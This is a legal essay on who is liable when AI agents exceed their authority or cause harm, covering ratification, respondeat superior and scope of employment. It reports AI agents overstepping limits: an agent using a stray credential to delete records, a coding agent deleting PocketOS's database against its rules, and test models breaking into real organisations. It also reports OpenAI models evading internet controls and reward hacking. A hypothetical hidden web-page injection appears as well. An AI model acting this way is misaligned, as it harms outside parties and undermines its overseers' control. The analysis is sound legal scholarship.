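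Once the manager has read the alert and the distributor starts selling the parts, the seller no longer needs to rely on the distributor's silence to prove ratification. If the alert went to a shared inbox that receives 300 alerts a day, the seller would have to prove that somebody read it, or that the distributor knew it was ignoring warnings in that inbox.

Some systems are designed to treat silence as approval. *ADRP* (2026), a protocol for disputes about AI agents' work, has the rule "Silence equals approval" once a time limit has passed. It is only a draft proposal on the website of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards. If the distributor and the seller had both agreed to such a rule, the distributor's silence would bind it under their agreement, and the seller would not need ratification.

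A dashboard that only the distributor uses is a harder case. Suppose it marks every order "approved" after 24 hours unless an employee objects. If the distributor chose that setting for orders above the ceiling, it arguably gave the AI agent actual authority in advance to place any such order that no employee objects to. If the developer supplied the setting and the distributor never noticed it, "approved" shows only that 24 hours passed without an objection. The distributor's position would be weaker if the system also emailed the seller "Your order has been approved", because the seller could then rely on § 4.08.

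Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) makes a similar argument about AI agents that buy things for consumers. The UETA lets individuals undo some mistakes, and a customer who can correct an error but chooses not to has arguably adopted the transaction. This argument is convincing if the customer saw a summary of the purchase with a cancel button, but much less so if the button was on a page they never opened, because they then made no choice.

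### Thousands of purchases over a weekend

Hoffman's *Agentic...Zombies?* describes a harder case from a paper he wrote with Bridget McCormack. A company gives an AI agent broad authority to buy supplies. Over a weekend the agent makes 12,000 purchases from hundreds of suppliers and, because of a configuration error, accepts a clause requiring the company to cover certain supplier losses. On Monday employees accept the goods and pay the invoices as usual. Hoffman thinks the company may have ratified the clause without seeing it, and that the defence "I didn't know" conflicts with the rule on wilful blindness.

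That conclusion seems too quick when applied to what happened on Monday morning. The employees knew they had not read the contracts, but they had no reason to think that the AI agent had accepted unusual terms. In *Henderson* the majority relied on repeated audit findings. If no warning of that kind were required, anyone who used software to buy in bulk would count as wilfully ignorant.

Suppose an engineer finds the error on Wednesday and tells the head of purchasing. If the company keeps using the goods after that, it is choosing to keep the benefit of contracts that it knows may contain the clause. It could not claim that nobody had time to read 12,000 contracts, since software can search them for the clause in minutes. The company would have to decide which purchases to keep, and it would be bound by the clause in any of those contracts that contained it.

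The seller's case is strongest if the distributor deliberately avoided learning when the AI agent exceeded its authority. Suppose the distributor's purchasing director hears that the agent sometimes exceeds the ceiling, and responds by switching off the alerts. If the distributor then keeps and sells the parts from an oversized order, a court could fairly hold that it accepted the risk.

Even so, deliberate ignorance substitutes only for knowledge, and the seller must still show that the distributor did something to assent to this particular order. In *Siener v. Zeff* (2008), which DeMott discusses, a lawyer settled a client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission and stole the money. The client then received $25,000 from a fund for victims of dishonest lawyers. A Colorado court held that accepting this payment did not clearly ratify the settlement, since nothing in the paperwork said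 that it would. Switching off the alerts is likewise not assent to every order the AI agent might place. If the parts are still in their boxes when the director learns of the order, the distributor can send them back.

### Ratifying a tort

A principal can also ratify a tort. In one of the Restatement's illustrations, a used-car salesman defames a competitor on television, although he has no authority to make public statements for the dealer. The dealer ratifies the defamation by congratulating him on his appearance.

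Under § 7.04, a principal is liable for harmful conduct that it ratifies if the conduct was a tort, or would have been one if the principal had done it. The second alternative is useful for claims about AI agents because the supplier would not have to show that software can commit a tort. Ratification can also expose an employer to punitive damages.

The supplier would still struggle to recover its $400,000 loss under § 7.04. The distributor gained nothing when the AI agent deleted the stock records, and switching the agent back on the next morning does not show approval of the deletion. The result could be different if the agent had used the same credential to copy the supplier's confidential price list. A purchasing manager who knew where the list came from and used it to negotiate would be keeping the benefit of the wrong.

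### Whether a tool's act needs ratifying

Mik objects that apparent authority is redundant if the AI agent is a tool, and the same objection applies to ratification. Section 4.01 defines ratification as affirming an act "done by another". If the $80,000 order was the distributor's own act, there is no other person's act to affirm. Hoffman similarly reads § 14 of the UETA as a rule that an AI agent's acts are its deployer's acts.

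This objection is right about orders that already bind the distributor, which probably include most ordinary purchases. It does not cover an order that did not bind the distributor because the seller knew about the ceiling. If the distributor keeps the parts from such an order, a court needs a rule for what the distributor owes.

Ratification is easier to apply to software than most of agency law because the required assent and knowledge must come from the principal, which is a person or a company. The agent only has to have acted, or claimed to act, for the principal. In *Henderson*, the majority accepted that a principal can ratify the acts of someone who only pretended to be its agent. The pretender is still a legal person, so a court would have to extend the rule to software, but it would not have to treat the software as having consented to anything or owed anyone loyalty.

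A court could instead apply contract law and treat the seller's delivery as a new offer, which the distributor accepts by keeping the parts. The price would normally still be $80,000, but the contract would begin when the distributor accepted the parts, rather than when the AI agent placed the order, as it would with ratification. That could matter if the order made the buyer responsible for damage during transport and 200 parts arrived broken. The distributor would have to pay for the broken parts if it ratified the order, but could refuse them if it made a new contract at its warehouse.

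## Respondeat superior when the wrongdoer is software

The supplier that lost its stock records probably cannot show that the distributor ratified the deletion. If the distributor's clerk had deleted them, the supplier would not need to show ratification, because respondeat superior makes an employer liable for an employee's wrong whether or not the employer approved of it. The supplier will want the same rule to apply to the AI agent.

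### What the supplier would have to prove

Under § 7.07 of the Restatement, the supplier has to prove that someone was an employee, that this employee committed a tort, and that the tort fell within the scope of employment.

Suppose the wrongdoer is a clerk in the distributor's purchasing department. She finds a password for the supplier's system in an old email, logs in without permission and deletes what she takes to be duplicate entries. She is an employee, and her carelessness is negligence. Because she deleted the supplier's records deliberately, she may also have committed the tort of conversion. In *Thyroff v. Nationwide* (2007), New York's highest court held that conversion can cover electronic records. The supplier and the distributor would argue mainly about the scope of her employment.

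Respondeat superior applies only when the employee has committed a tort. If a delivery driver is driving carefully and a cyclist swerves into the van, the driver has done nothing wrong and the employer owes the cyclist nothing. A District of Columbia court wrote in *Convit v. Wilson* (2009) that "the master's liability is limited to that of the servant" (quoted in Lior, *AI Entities as AI Agents*, 2020).

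If the AI agent deletes the records, the supplier has trouble establishing two of the three elements, an employee and a tort. Under the Restatement, an employee is a kind of agent, and software cannot be an agent. A court might still treat the software as an employee by analogy, since the distributor controls it at least as closely as it controls a clerk. The lack of a tort is a more serious problem, because a tort is a breach of a legal duty and software owes no duties, so there seems to be no wrong for which the distributor could be liable.

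### A wrong without a remedy, or no wrong at all

An employer can be liable even if the victim could not have sued the employee. In *Schubert v. August Schubert Wagon Co.* (1928), a man driving for his employer carelessly injured his own wife. New York law did not then let a wife sue her husband for negligence. The state's highest court still let her recover from the employer, because the husband had driven carelessly and his immunity protected only him.

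The supplier could argue that the AI agent is in the husband's position, careless but impossible to sue. The distributor would answer that the husband owed his wife a duty to drive carefully and the law merely denied her a remedy against him, whereas the AI agent never owed the supplier any duty.

Who is right depends on what the doctrine transfers to the employer. *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* (Huberman, 2021) contrasts theories that make the employer take over the cost of the employee's liability with theories that attribute the employee's act to the employer. Under the first kind, the employer has nothing to take over, because software has no liability. Under the second, a court can ask whether the deletion would have been wrongful if the distributor had done it, because the distributor, unlike the software, owes duties to other people.

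The House of Lords took the narrower view in *Staveley Iron & Chemical v. Jones* (1956), where a crane's load injured a worker. It held that the employer was vicariously liable only if the crane driver had been negligent.

Section 7.07 of the Restatement requires the employee to have committed a tort, but § 7.04, the rule on ratified torts, also covers conduct that would have been a tort had the principal done it. A US court could borrow that wording for software, but it would have to admit that it was extending § 7.07.

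### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's Legal Statement

In England, the clearest rejection of vicarious liability for AI is in the *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms*, which the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published on July 7, 2026. The Taskforce is an industry-led body that promotes the use of English law for new technology. A team of barristers drafted the Statement, which covers harm that nobody caused deliberately. It does not bind courts, but Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* that judges have widely cited the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities.

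Vicarious liability makes one person liable for another person's torts, as Mandagere (2026) explains in *You could be liable for not using AI*. An AI system is not a person, so on this argument nobody can be vicariously liable for what it does.

An employer is still vicariously liable if an employee uses AI negligently, which could help the supplier a good deal. If the distributor's IT manager carelessly left the supplier's credential in a folder that the AI agent could search, the manager may have committed a tort. The distributor would then be liable for the manager's carelessness, and the court would not have to decide whether software can do wrong. But the supplier needs to find a careless employee, and there may not be one if the AI agent found the credential in an email that the supplier had sent to the wrong address. The more work a company gives to software, the fewer employees there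 are whose mistakes could make it liable.

After a consultation, the Taskforce added an analysis of non-delegable duties. Someone who owes such a duty must ensure that care is taken, and cannot discharge it by giving the job to a competent contractor. In *Woodland v. Swimming Teachers Association* (2013), a pupil suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by contractors. The UK Supreme Court held that the education authority owed her such a duty, so it could be liable for the contractors' negligence.

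Mandagere lists the Statement's examples, which include an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work and a hospital's duty to its patients. In one example, an NHS Trust, which runs public hospitals, buys an AI diagnostic tool. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the Trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer, because diagnosis is part of the care the Trust has taken on. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the Trust can be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the use of AI. The Trust may then be able to recover its money from the developer. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) mentions doing this through a contractual promise to cover such losses or a claim under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978.

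Patients therefore get something close to vicarious liability for AI, but it is not clear how close. The duty in *Woodland* was to see that someone took care. Suppose the developer, the hospital and the doctor were all careful, and the tool still missed a tumour. Clyde & Co expect a defendant to argue that a doctor who reasonably relied on a wrong output breached no duty. A hospital could try a similar argument about its own duty, and a court would have to decide whether the hospital is liable when software fails although nobody was careless.

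The supplier is unlikely to benefit from these duties. It is not the distributor's patient or employee, and the distributor never took responsibility for its stock records. In England, the supplier would have to show that the distributor, an employee or the developer was negligent. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that the Taskforce thinks a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for an AI system's autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. After the PocketOS deletion, a company would struggle to argue that the misuse of a stray credential was unforeseeable. But even if the harm was foreseeable, the supplier bears the loss if nobody was at fault and the narrow rules on defective products do not apply.

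### Liability without a wrong

Lior would make the principal pay without requiring proof that anyone did wrong. Lior calls AI systems "judgment-proof" agents because they can never pay a court award, like an employee with no money. Other writers compare AI systems to products, animals or even slaves. Lior argues that all these comparisons lead to the same result, since in each one the thing that caused the harm cannot pay and the victim has to seek payment from a human who controls it.

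Lior accepts that such a principal is strictly speaking "primarily liable", because there is no other liability to take over. The label can matter for insurance, since a policy may cover a company's vicarious liability but not its primary liability.

Under this approach, a court does not measure the software's conduct against any standard. The supplier would have to prove that the AI agent deleted the records and that the distributor controlled the agent. The distributor would then owe the $400,000, even if it had been careful and the deletion had looked reasonable at the time.

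Lior's best argument is economic. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it can ignore them when it decides how much to use the software. Suppose a distributor takes every reasonable precaution, and each overnight run of its AI agent saves it $30 but carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing someone else a $400,000 loss. The expected loss is $40 per run, so the runs do more harm than good. The distributor will still run the software every night if it is liable only for negligence, but if it has to pay for every loss, it will stop or find a cheaper way to make the runs safe.

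This is a good argument for strict liability, but it goes well beyond respondeat superior. Suppose the supplier asks the distributor to tidy a shared database and wrongly labels its current stock records "duplicates, safe to delete". A careful clerk would delete them, and the distributor would owe nothing because the clerk had committed no tort. If an AI agent deletes them for the same reason, Lior's rule makes the distributor liable, unless the supplier's own mistake gives the distributor a defence. The distributor would then have a reason to keep using clerks even if the software made fewer mistakes.

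Huberman objects that making deployers pay for all the harm their machines cause would be "an absolute liability standard, foreign to tort law". Lior partly anticipates this objection by saying that strict liability is the right rule even for readers who reject the comparison with agents. But without that comparison, respondeat superior cannot justify strict liability, so the rule needs a separate defence.

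### Judging the software as a reasonable person

Huberman keeps the requirement that the agent commit a tort and argues that software can meet it. He would treat autonomous machines as "pure legal agents without legal personhood", a category he takes from Chopra and White. Such a machine can create liabilities for whoever deploys it but has none of its own.

A court would compare what the machine did with what a reasonable person would have done. If a self-driving car misses a stop sign and hits a pedestrian, the court would ask whether a reasonable driver would have noticed the sign. If so, the court would treat the car as having committed a tort for the purpose of respondeat superior, and the deployer would be liable if the tort was connected closely enough with the car's deployment.

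Huberman draws on a comparison by the law professor Ryan Abbott. If a crane operator lowers a steel frame in the wrong place and it hits a passer-by, a court asks whether the operator was negligent. If the crane is faulty and tips over, the court asks whether the product was defective. Now suppose a computer is operating the crane and lowers the frame in the wrong place. Current law treats this like the faulty crane, but Abbott thinks it has more in common with the operator's mistake, because the computer was doing the operator's job and went wrong in the same way. (Abbott was one of the experts whom the Taskforce's drafters consulted, but the Statement did not go down this road.)

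Judging outward conduct is also more practical. Jeffrey Gurney, whose work on self-driving cars Huberman discusses, points out that a product claim over software needs expensive experts to examine the algorithms and sensor data. If the court judges outward conduct instead, the supplier could rely on a log showing that the AI agent logged in with a credential it had not been given for the task and then sent a delete command.

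Huberman admits that treating software as a wrongdoer is a legal fiction, but defends it with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance. The easiest way to predict a chess computer's next move is to assume it wants to win, whether or not it wants anything. Huberman thinks courts can likewise judge a machine's behaviour without deciding whether it has a mind.

That explains why the fiction is convenient, but Huberman relies on fairness to argue that the distributor should pay. A company uses an autonomous machine because the machine can choose how to do a job, and the risk that it will choose badly comes with that benefit. The company could have been liable if it had made the same mistake itself, and it should not escape liability by using a machine.

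Huberman wrote about physical machines that injure people or damage property, but the same reasoning fits the stock records. A reasonable clerk would not wipe another company's records using a password she had not been given for the task. The supplier would therefore win, provided the deletion fell within the equivalent of the scope of employment. If the supplier had mislabelled the records, it would lose, as it would if a clerk had deleted them and it sued her employer.

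The test is harder to apply to torts that depend on intention. Negligence is mostly about outward conduct, but conversion requires an intention to deal with the property, and the supplier may prefer conversion because negligence claims for pure economic loss often fail. Ayres and Balkin's presumption about what an AI program intends would supply the required intention. They cite a rule in the Restatement (Second) of Torts that treats people as intending a result if they know it is substantially certain to follow. The delete command was certain to cause the loss of the records. The presumption would be easy to accept if a log showed that the AI agent had listed the files as the supplier's before deleting them.

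*Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis, 2022) reaches a similar result by proposing that a corporation "employs" an algorithm if the corporation has substantial control over the algorithm and gets substantial benefits from it. The corporation would then be liable for harm as if the algorithm were a human employee, which suggests that a court should hold the software to a human standard. The distributor clearly benefits from its purchasing agent and chooses the agent's tasks and permissions, although the developer controls the model.

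Diamantis has since become more cautious. *Vicarious Liability for AI* (2023) sets out criteria for any such scheme, including just outcomes for victims, a realistic chance of adoption and encouragement for explainable software, and concludes that most available schemes fail them. Huberman's test looks weak on explainability, because a company whose software behaves well gains nothing under it from being able to explain how the software works.

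### Judging the software by its accident rate

The reasonable-person standard can also be too lenient for software. Suppose an AI purchasing agent overlooks a warning on page 14,000 of a supplier's documents. It has met the standard because no human clerk would have found the warning, even if every other AI purchasing agent on the market would have.

*Reasonable AI* (Diamantis, 2025) proposes treating an algorithm as negligent if its injury rate is higher than the combined rate for all the humans and AI systems engaged in the same type of conduct.

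Suppose clerks carry out 1 million data-cleaning tasks a year and wrongly destroy someone's records in 10 of them, while AI agents carry out another million and do so in 4. The combined rate is 7 per million, so a product that goes wrong 6 times per million tasks is not negligent. A few years later, AI agents carry out 9 million tasks at the same average error rate, making 36 wrongful deletions, while clerks still make 10. The combined rate is now 4.6 per million, so the same product is negligent. Diamantis counts this as an advantage, because the standard would tighten as AI improved and spread. It would also give companies a reason to release only algorithms that make people safer overall.

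The supplier's claim would depend on the product's track record across all its customers. If the purchasing agent wrongly destroys records only 3 times per million tasks, the supplier loses, even though the distributor would have been liable if a clerk had done the same thing with the same password. That is hard to justify to the supplier, since a driver with an excellent record is still liable for running a red light.

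The standard also requires data. Car makers and insurers can count crashes per mile, but nobody keeps comparable figures for destroyed stock records. It is unclear what would count as "the same type of conduct", since the AI agent might have a good record on purchasing tasks overall but a terrible one on those where it comes across a stray credential. Accident rates seem better suited to deciding whether a developer should have released a product than to deciding who pays for one deletion.

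### No lower duty for using software

Ayres and Balkin argue that nobody should get a reduced duty of care by replacing a person with an AI agent. To apply this principle, a court would have to compare what the supplier could have recovered before and after the replacement. *Tort Law and AI* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, argues that tort law should be "tech-impartial", neither encouraging nor discouraging a new technology that creates the same level of risk as the old one. The chapter adds that new technology should not erode victims' rights when it replaces existing systems of work.

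The Taskforce's account of English law fails this test. Suppose a clerk and an AI agent would each wrongly delete a supplier's records once in five years. The distributor is vicariously liable for the clerk's deletion. If it replaces her with the software, it is liable only if the supplier can prove that a human or a company was at fault, so the switch reduces its liability without making anyone safer. Lior's rule imposes too much liability, because the distributor would have to pay for deletions that would not have been wrongful if a clerk had made them.

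It is less clear what the principle requires a court to do. Ayres and Balkin say that the standard for AI should match the standard for humans, whether negligence, strict liability or the very high standard that applies to fiduciaries. But they also put the duty of reasonable care on the people and organisations that use the software. A distributor could carefully choose, test and monitor its software, and the software could still do something no reasonable clerk would do. If the court looks only at the distributor's care, the supplier loses a claim it would have had against the clerk's employer. To avoid a lower duty, the court must also judge the software's conduct, which leads back to Huberman's test.

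Comparing the software with a human worker also requires a person whose work the software has taken over. The comparison is easy when the software replaces a purchasing clerk. It is harder when the software makes 12,000 purchases in a weekend, because no company would have asked a clerk to do that. A court could ask how a reasonable clerk would have handled each purchase, but the main risk may come from making so many purchases without supervision.

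O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) would supply the missing duty by imposing legal duties on AI agents themselves. They argue that leading AI systems can already read and reason about laws written in ordinary language, so developers could build them to follow a broad range of existing laws. If the purchasing agent had a legal duty not to use credentials without permission, it would have breached that duty, and the supplier could point to a wrong for which the distributor should be liable. They acknowledge that this would significantly change the kinds of things the law recognises. Imposing such duties would probably take legislation, whereas a court could adopt Huberman's test by extending the case law.

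### Which justifications survive

Courts have several reasons for holding employers liable for their employees' wrongs, and some of these reasons fit software better than others.

Enterprise risk is the idea that a business should bear the losses characteristic of its activities. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunk Coast Guard sailor returning to his ship turned wheels on the wall of a drydock, and the ship fell against the wall. A federal appeals court held the government liable even though the sailor was not trying to serve it. The court relied on a "deeply rooted sentiment" that a business should not be able to disclaim accidents characteristic of its activities.

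Enterprise risk remains a good reason for liability when the agent is software. Misused credentials are a characteristic risk of giving software access to other companies' systems, much as drunk sailors were a characteristic risk of running a ship. The case for liability may even be stronger, because a sailor has a private life that can cause accidents and the purchasing agent does not. But enterprise risk explains only why an employer should be responsible for a wrong, not what makes something a wrong. In Huberman's account, it connects an employee's tort to the business, so a tort is still required.

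Compensation is another reason to hold employers liable, since an employer can usually pay and an employee often cannot. Software can never pay, so victims need a solvent defendant even more. The supplier could have sued both a human clerk and the distributor, but it cannot sue the software. The need for compensation does not establish that the distributor should be the one to pay, however. The developer may be much richer, and a distributor with $20,000 in the bank could not cover the supplier's loss. Insurance can spread the loss among many businesses, but Clyde & Co warn that some existing policies neither clearly cover nor clearly exclude losses from AI-assisted decisions.

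In *Bazley v. Curry* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada held a children's care home liable for an employee's sexual abuse of children. The court cautioned that making an employer pay for a wrong with no real connection to the risks of its business turns the employer into an involuntary insurer. A scheme for AI agents based only on compensating victims would do the same to the businesses that use them.

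Deterrence changes the most when software replaces an employee. Vicarious liability encourages employers to select, train and supervise staff carefully, but employees also have reasons to be careful. They can be sued or dismissed, and an employer may recover from them what it paid the victim. In *Lister v. Romford Ice* (1957), a lorry driver reversed into his father, who worked for the same company. The company paid the father, and the House of Lords held that it could recover the money from the son.

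*AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (Cheong, Hua and colleagues, 2026) concludes that respondeat superior does not fit AI agents, because an AI agent has no assets, reputation or freedom at stake and so liability cannot deter it. Kolt argues that monitoring and enforcement might not work either, because AI agents make decisions that people cannot interpret, at unprecedented speed and scale.

These are good reasons to doubt that a lawsuit would deter the software, but weaker reasons to excuse the distributor, which has more direct control over its software than over its staff. It can tell a clerk not to use other people's passwords and discipline her if she does, but it can configure the AI agent's access so that the agent never sees those passwords. If the distributor has to pay when it fails to restrict access this way, it has a reason to do so.

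Replacing an AI agent is also less likely to prevent a repeat of the mistake than replacing an employee. If the distributor fires a careless clerk, the next one will probably not make the same mistake, but a new copy of the AI agent may do the same thing with the next stray credential. So may the copies that other companies are running. The distributor can change the permissions or switch to another product, but only the developer can correct a fault in the model for everyone.

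## Scope of employment when an AI agent departs from its instructions

An employer is not liable for everything its employees do. Even if a US court treated the distributor as the AI agent's employer, and treated the deletion of the stock records as a tort although software owes no legal duties, the supplier would still have to show that the deletion fell within the scope of employment. The distributor would reply that nobody told the software to touch another company's records.

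That reply is not enough by itself, because an employer can be liable for acts it has forbidden. In *Limpus v. London General Omnibus* (1862), a bus driver caused an accident by pulling across the road in front of a competitor, although his company had ordered its drivers not to race or obstruct rival buses. The company was still liable because he was doing the job it had given him, however badly. Instructions matter less in tort than in contract. A spending ceiling that the seller knows about can free the distributor from the $80,000 order, but a rule against using stray credentials would not free it from the supplier's $400,000 claim.

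### The purpose test

Under § 7.07(2) of the Restatement, employees act within the scope of employment when they perform assigned work or engage in a course of conduct subject to the employer's control. An act falls outside the scope when it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. Mixed motives don't take an act outside the scope. For example, a clerk who rushes a job because she wants to go home is still acting within the scope, because she intends to do the job.

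Judges call a small departure from the job a detour and a large one a frolic. The word "frolic" comes from *Joel v. Morison* (1834), in which an English judge said that a master is liable if his servant takes a detour while on the master's business, but not if the servant is "on a frolic of his own".

If the distributor's driver leaves his route for two blocks to buy coffee and hits a cyclist, he is on a detour, and the distributor will probably have to pay. If he instead finishes his deliveries, drives the van 60 miles to a casino and hits a cyclist outside it, he is on a frolic, and the cyclist can sue only him, unless the distributor was itself careless, for example in hiring him.

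A frolic can also end. In *Riley v. Standard Oil* (1921), an employer sent a driver to fetch paint from a railway yard, but the driver first took scrap wood to his sister's house, four blocks in the wrong direction. He hit a boy while driving back towards the yard. New York's highest court held that he had returned to his employer's business by then.

### Bushey and the risks of an enterprise

In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States*, a drunk Coast Guard sailor turned the wheels on a drydock wall. The appeals court could not find that he did it to serve the Coast Guard, but Judge Henry Friendly held the government liable because the damage arose from a risk characteristic of its activity. Sailors had to cross the drydock to reach their ship, and some would come back drunk. It was foreseeable that one of them would damage something on the way, even if nobody could have predicted that he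 would turn those wheels.

Friendly distinguished the *Bushey* test from foreseeability in negligence, which depends on whether the danger was great enough that a careful person would have taken precautions. Under *Bushey*, an employer may be liable for the sort of harm that comes with running the business, even if no reasonable precaution would have prevented it.

Friendly illustrated the test's limits with variations on the facts. The government would not have been liable if the sailor had set fire to the bar where he had been drinking, because his employment created no special risk there. It also would not have been liable if he had recognised a guard at the drydock as his wife's lover and shot him.

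Courts disagree about which test to use. The Restatement bases its test on the employee's purpose, while California's courts use a version of Friendly's test. English courts ask how closely the wrong was connected with the job, but motive can still decide the case. In *WM Morrison Supermarkets v. Various Claimants* (2020), an internal auditor put the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues online. He had received the data for his work, but the UK Supreme Court held that the company was not vicariously liable because he was pursuing a personal vendetta against it.

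### Software without a private life

The purpose test works for people because they have lives outside their jobs. The driver in *Riley* made a detour to his sister's house, and the auditor at Morrisons leaked payroll data because he held a grudge against the company. An AI agent has no personal life, so a court has no personal purpose to contrast with the employer's business.

Read literally, § 7.07(2) leads to one of two extremes. If software has no intentions, it never intends to serve its employer, and a court could treat any departure from assigned work as a frolic. If software has only the goals that people give it, it never has a purpose of its own, and nothing it does is a frolic. Neither reading helps a court decide which departures are frolics.

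The clearest frolic involving an AI agent would be one committed by an employee who uses it. If the distributor's warehouse manager uses the purchasing agent on a Sunday to get into his ex-wife's email, the distributor can rely on § 7.07(2) because the manager is acting for his own purposes, and a court need not consider what the software intended.

When no person has misused the software, a court needs an observable substitute for purpose, and the best candidate is the goal the company assigned. The court could ask whether the act was a recognisable way of pursuing that goal, even a very bad one. A company that assigned a broad goal, such as running the whole supply chain, would then be liable for a wider range of acts than one that only told its agent to buy brake pads. This seems fair because the first company also delegated more.

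Permissions are a less suitable boundary for the scope of employment. If liability stopped where permission stopped, the distributor could escape it by writing a long list of prohibitions, and *Limpus* would have been decided the other way. The systems the software could access are more useful evidence of scope, because an AI agent that can open a supplier's system creates a risk for that supplier regardless of its instructions.

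The log can connect the goal to the act by showing each step in between. It may also include the model's written reasoning, which is less reliable than the sequence of commands because a model's explanation of an action does not always match what produced it. Courts should treat that reasoning with some caution.

### The deleted stock records under both tests

Suppose the log shows that the AI agent was trying to order brake pads. The supplier's system rejected the order because it listed the pads as out of stock, and the AI agent deleted the stock records to clear the error. The deletion falls within the scope of employment under the purpose test because the agent was trying to buy the pads, even by a very bad method. It also falls within the scope under *Bushey*, because the distributor's business brought the software into contact with the supplier's system.

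Now suppose the order went through at once, but the AI agent then spent two hours opening files unrelated to any purchase and finally deleted the stock records. A court that uses the assigned goal as a substitute for purpose would probably call this a frolic. Under *Bushey* the supplier should still win, because losing track of the task is a characteristic risk of software that works unsupervised for hours.

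In a third version, an outsider hides text on a web page telling any AI agent that reads it to delete the supplier's records. An employer is liable when a clerk carelessly obeys a forged email from her manager, because she thinks she is doing her job, whereas a clerk who deletes the records for a bribe is serving herself. The AI agent is more like the first clerk, because it gains nothing from the attacker. The distributor should therefore not be able to treat the attack as a frolic, although it could argue that a careful clerk would have fallen for the same trick.

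The distributor therefore has a real chance of escaping liability only in the second version, and only in a state that uses the purpose test. This is odd because the software was least under control in that version.

### The PocketOS deletion

The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database also departed from its instructions. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, the agent was working in a staging environment (a copy of the system for testing changes), and nobody confirmed the deletion.

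PocketOS deployed the agent and was also its main victim, so it had no one else to sue as the agent's employer under respondeat superior. But suppose a car rental firm that used PocketOS's platform lost a weekend's bookings during the outage and sued PocketOS in tort. The deletion would fall within the scope of employment under either test. The agent was trying to remove an obstacle to its assigned task, and damage to live data is a typical risk of letting software change a company's systems.

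Brinsa argues that the agent broke its written rules but "never exceeded the access it had been handed". "Handed" is slightly too strong, since the agent found the digital key in an unrelated file and nobody had supplied it for this task. But the point about access is sound, because PocketOS's rules are evidence of what the company wanted, while the key within the agent's reach largely determined how much damage the agent could do.

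Afterwards the agent wrote a confession listing the principles it had violated. A confession like this would be good evidence of what a human employee knew and why she acted, but it is much weaker evidence about a language model, because the model wrote it after the event in response to a new prompt. It does not prove that the rules influenced the agent's earlier steps.

### AI models that broke into other companies during tests

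In July 2026, two AI developers disclosed that models they were testing had broken into outside organisations. Each was also the deployer of its models, so a court would not have to choose between developer and deployer.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic had instructed the models to break into fictional targets and told them they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing firm, and they mostly treated the real systems they reached as part of the exercise.

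A comparable human case would be a locksmith whose employer sends him to pick the locks on a film set and forgets to close the gate to the street. If he starts on real houses because he thinks they are part of the set, he is still doing his job. By the same reasoning, the software's break-ins would fall within the scope of employment under the purpose test. They would also fall within it under *Bushey*, because a company that tests software's ability to break into computers runs a characteristic risk that the software will break into the wrong ones.

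The three models behaved differently once there were signs that the targets were real. One noticed the signs and continued, in some runs reasoning that the real company must be part of the exercise. Another considered that the targets might be real but concluded that it was still in a simulation, and the newest stopped. A court might find the first model's conduct more blameworthy, but not further from the assigned task. Anthropic reports no evidence of "a model pursuing a goal of its own". This is reassuring about the models, but it would help the victims in a respondeat superior claim because it places the break-ins within the assigned work.

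OpenAI's incident is harder to classify. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI says the models' actions were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks, and warns of dangerous actions "that no human directed". It says a primary cause was that the models were trying to cheat by finding the answers to their test. Some stopped working on their own tasks and began helping other copies.

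If an employee broke into another company's office to steal the answers to a test set by her employer, the employer could argue under § 7.07(2) that she was acting for herself. She would have cheated to get a good mark, which defeats the employer's purpose of finding out what she can do. OpenAI could make a similar argument about its models, but it would be weaker, because a model has no career to advance and its pursuit of high scores comes from how the developer trained it.

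OpenAI itself notes that AI systems have long engaged in reward hacking, or getting a high score in ways their designers did not intend, and cites an example from a decade earlier. Cheating is thus a characteristic risk of training and testing these models, so under *Bushey*, evidence of misalignment could support the victim's claim. A rule based on purpose would let a developer use the same evidence to argue that it was not liable. This is a good reason to prefer *Bushey* for AI agents.

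### Yao's three categories

A different way to sort these cases comes from Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*. Yao classifies each harmful step by the relationship between the person's plan and what the AI system did:

- In **pure tool use**, a person controls each step, as with a calculator or a search engine. The ordinary rules on defective products and warnings apply.
- In **collaborative planning**, the person and the system divide the work. The person may set a goal and leave the means to the AI agent, or the system may give advice that the person carries out.
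- In **autonomous drift**, the AI agent changes its own intermediate goals or acts without checking with the user, and ends up outside any plan the user endorsed.

Yao proposes that courts distinguish drift from collaboration by checking the log for a human goal and a chain of steps connecting it to the harm. If the chain exists, the step counts as collaboration even if the user never authorised it. Courts would also check whether the step was within the AI agent's permissions, and whether it was high-risk and taken without confirmation. A step is high-risk if, for example, it is irreversible or harms outsiders. High risk triggers a duty to ask the user first, but does not turn collaboration into drift.

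In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking opportunity, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. Yao treats this as collaboration because the sponsorship was a means to the man's goal. The deletion that cleared the way for the brake pads would also be collaboration, while the deletion after two hours of unrelated browsing would be drift.

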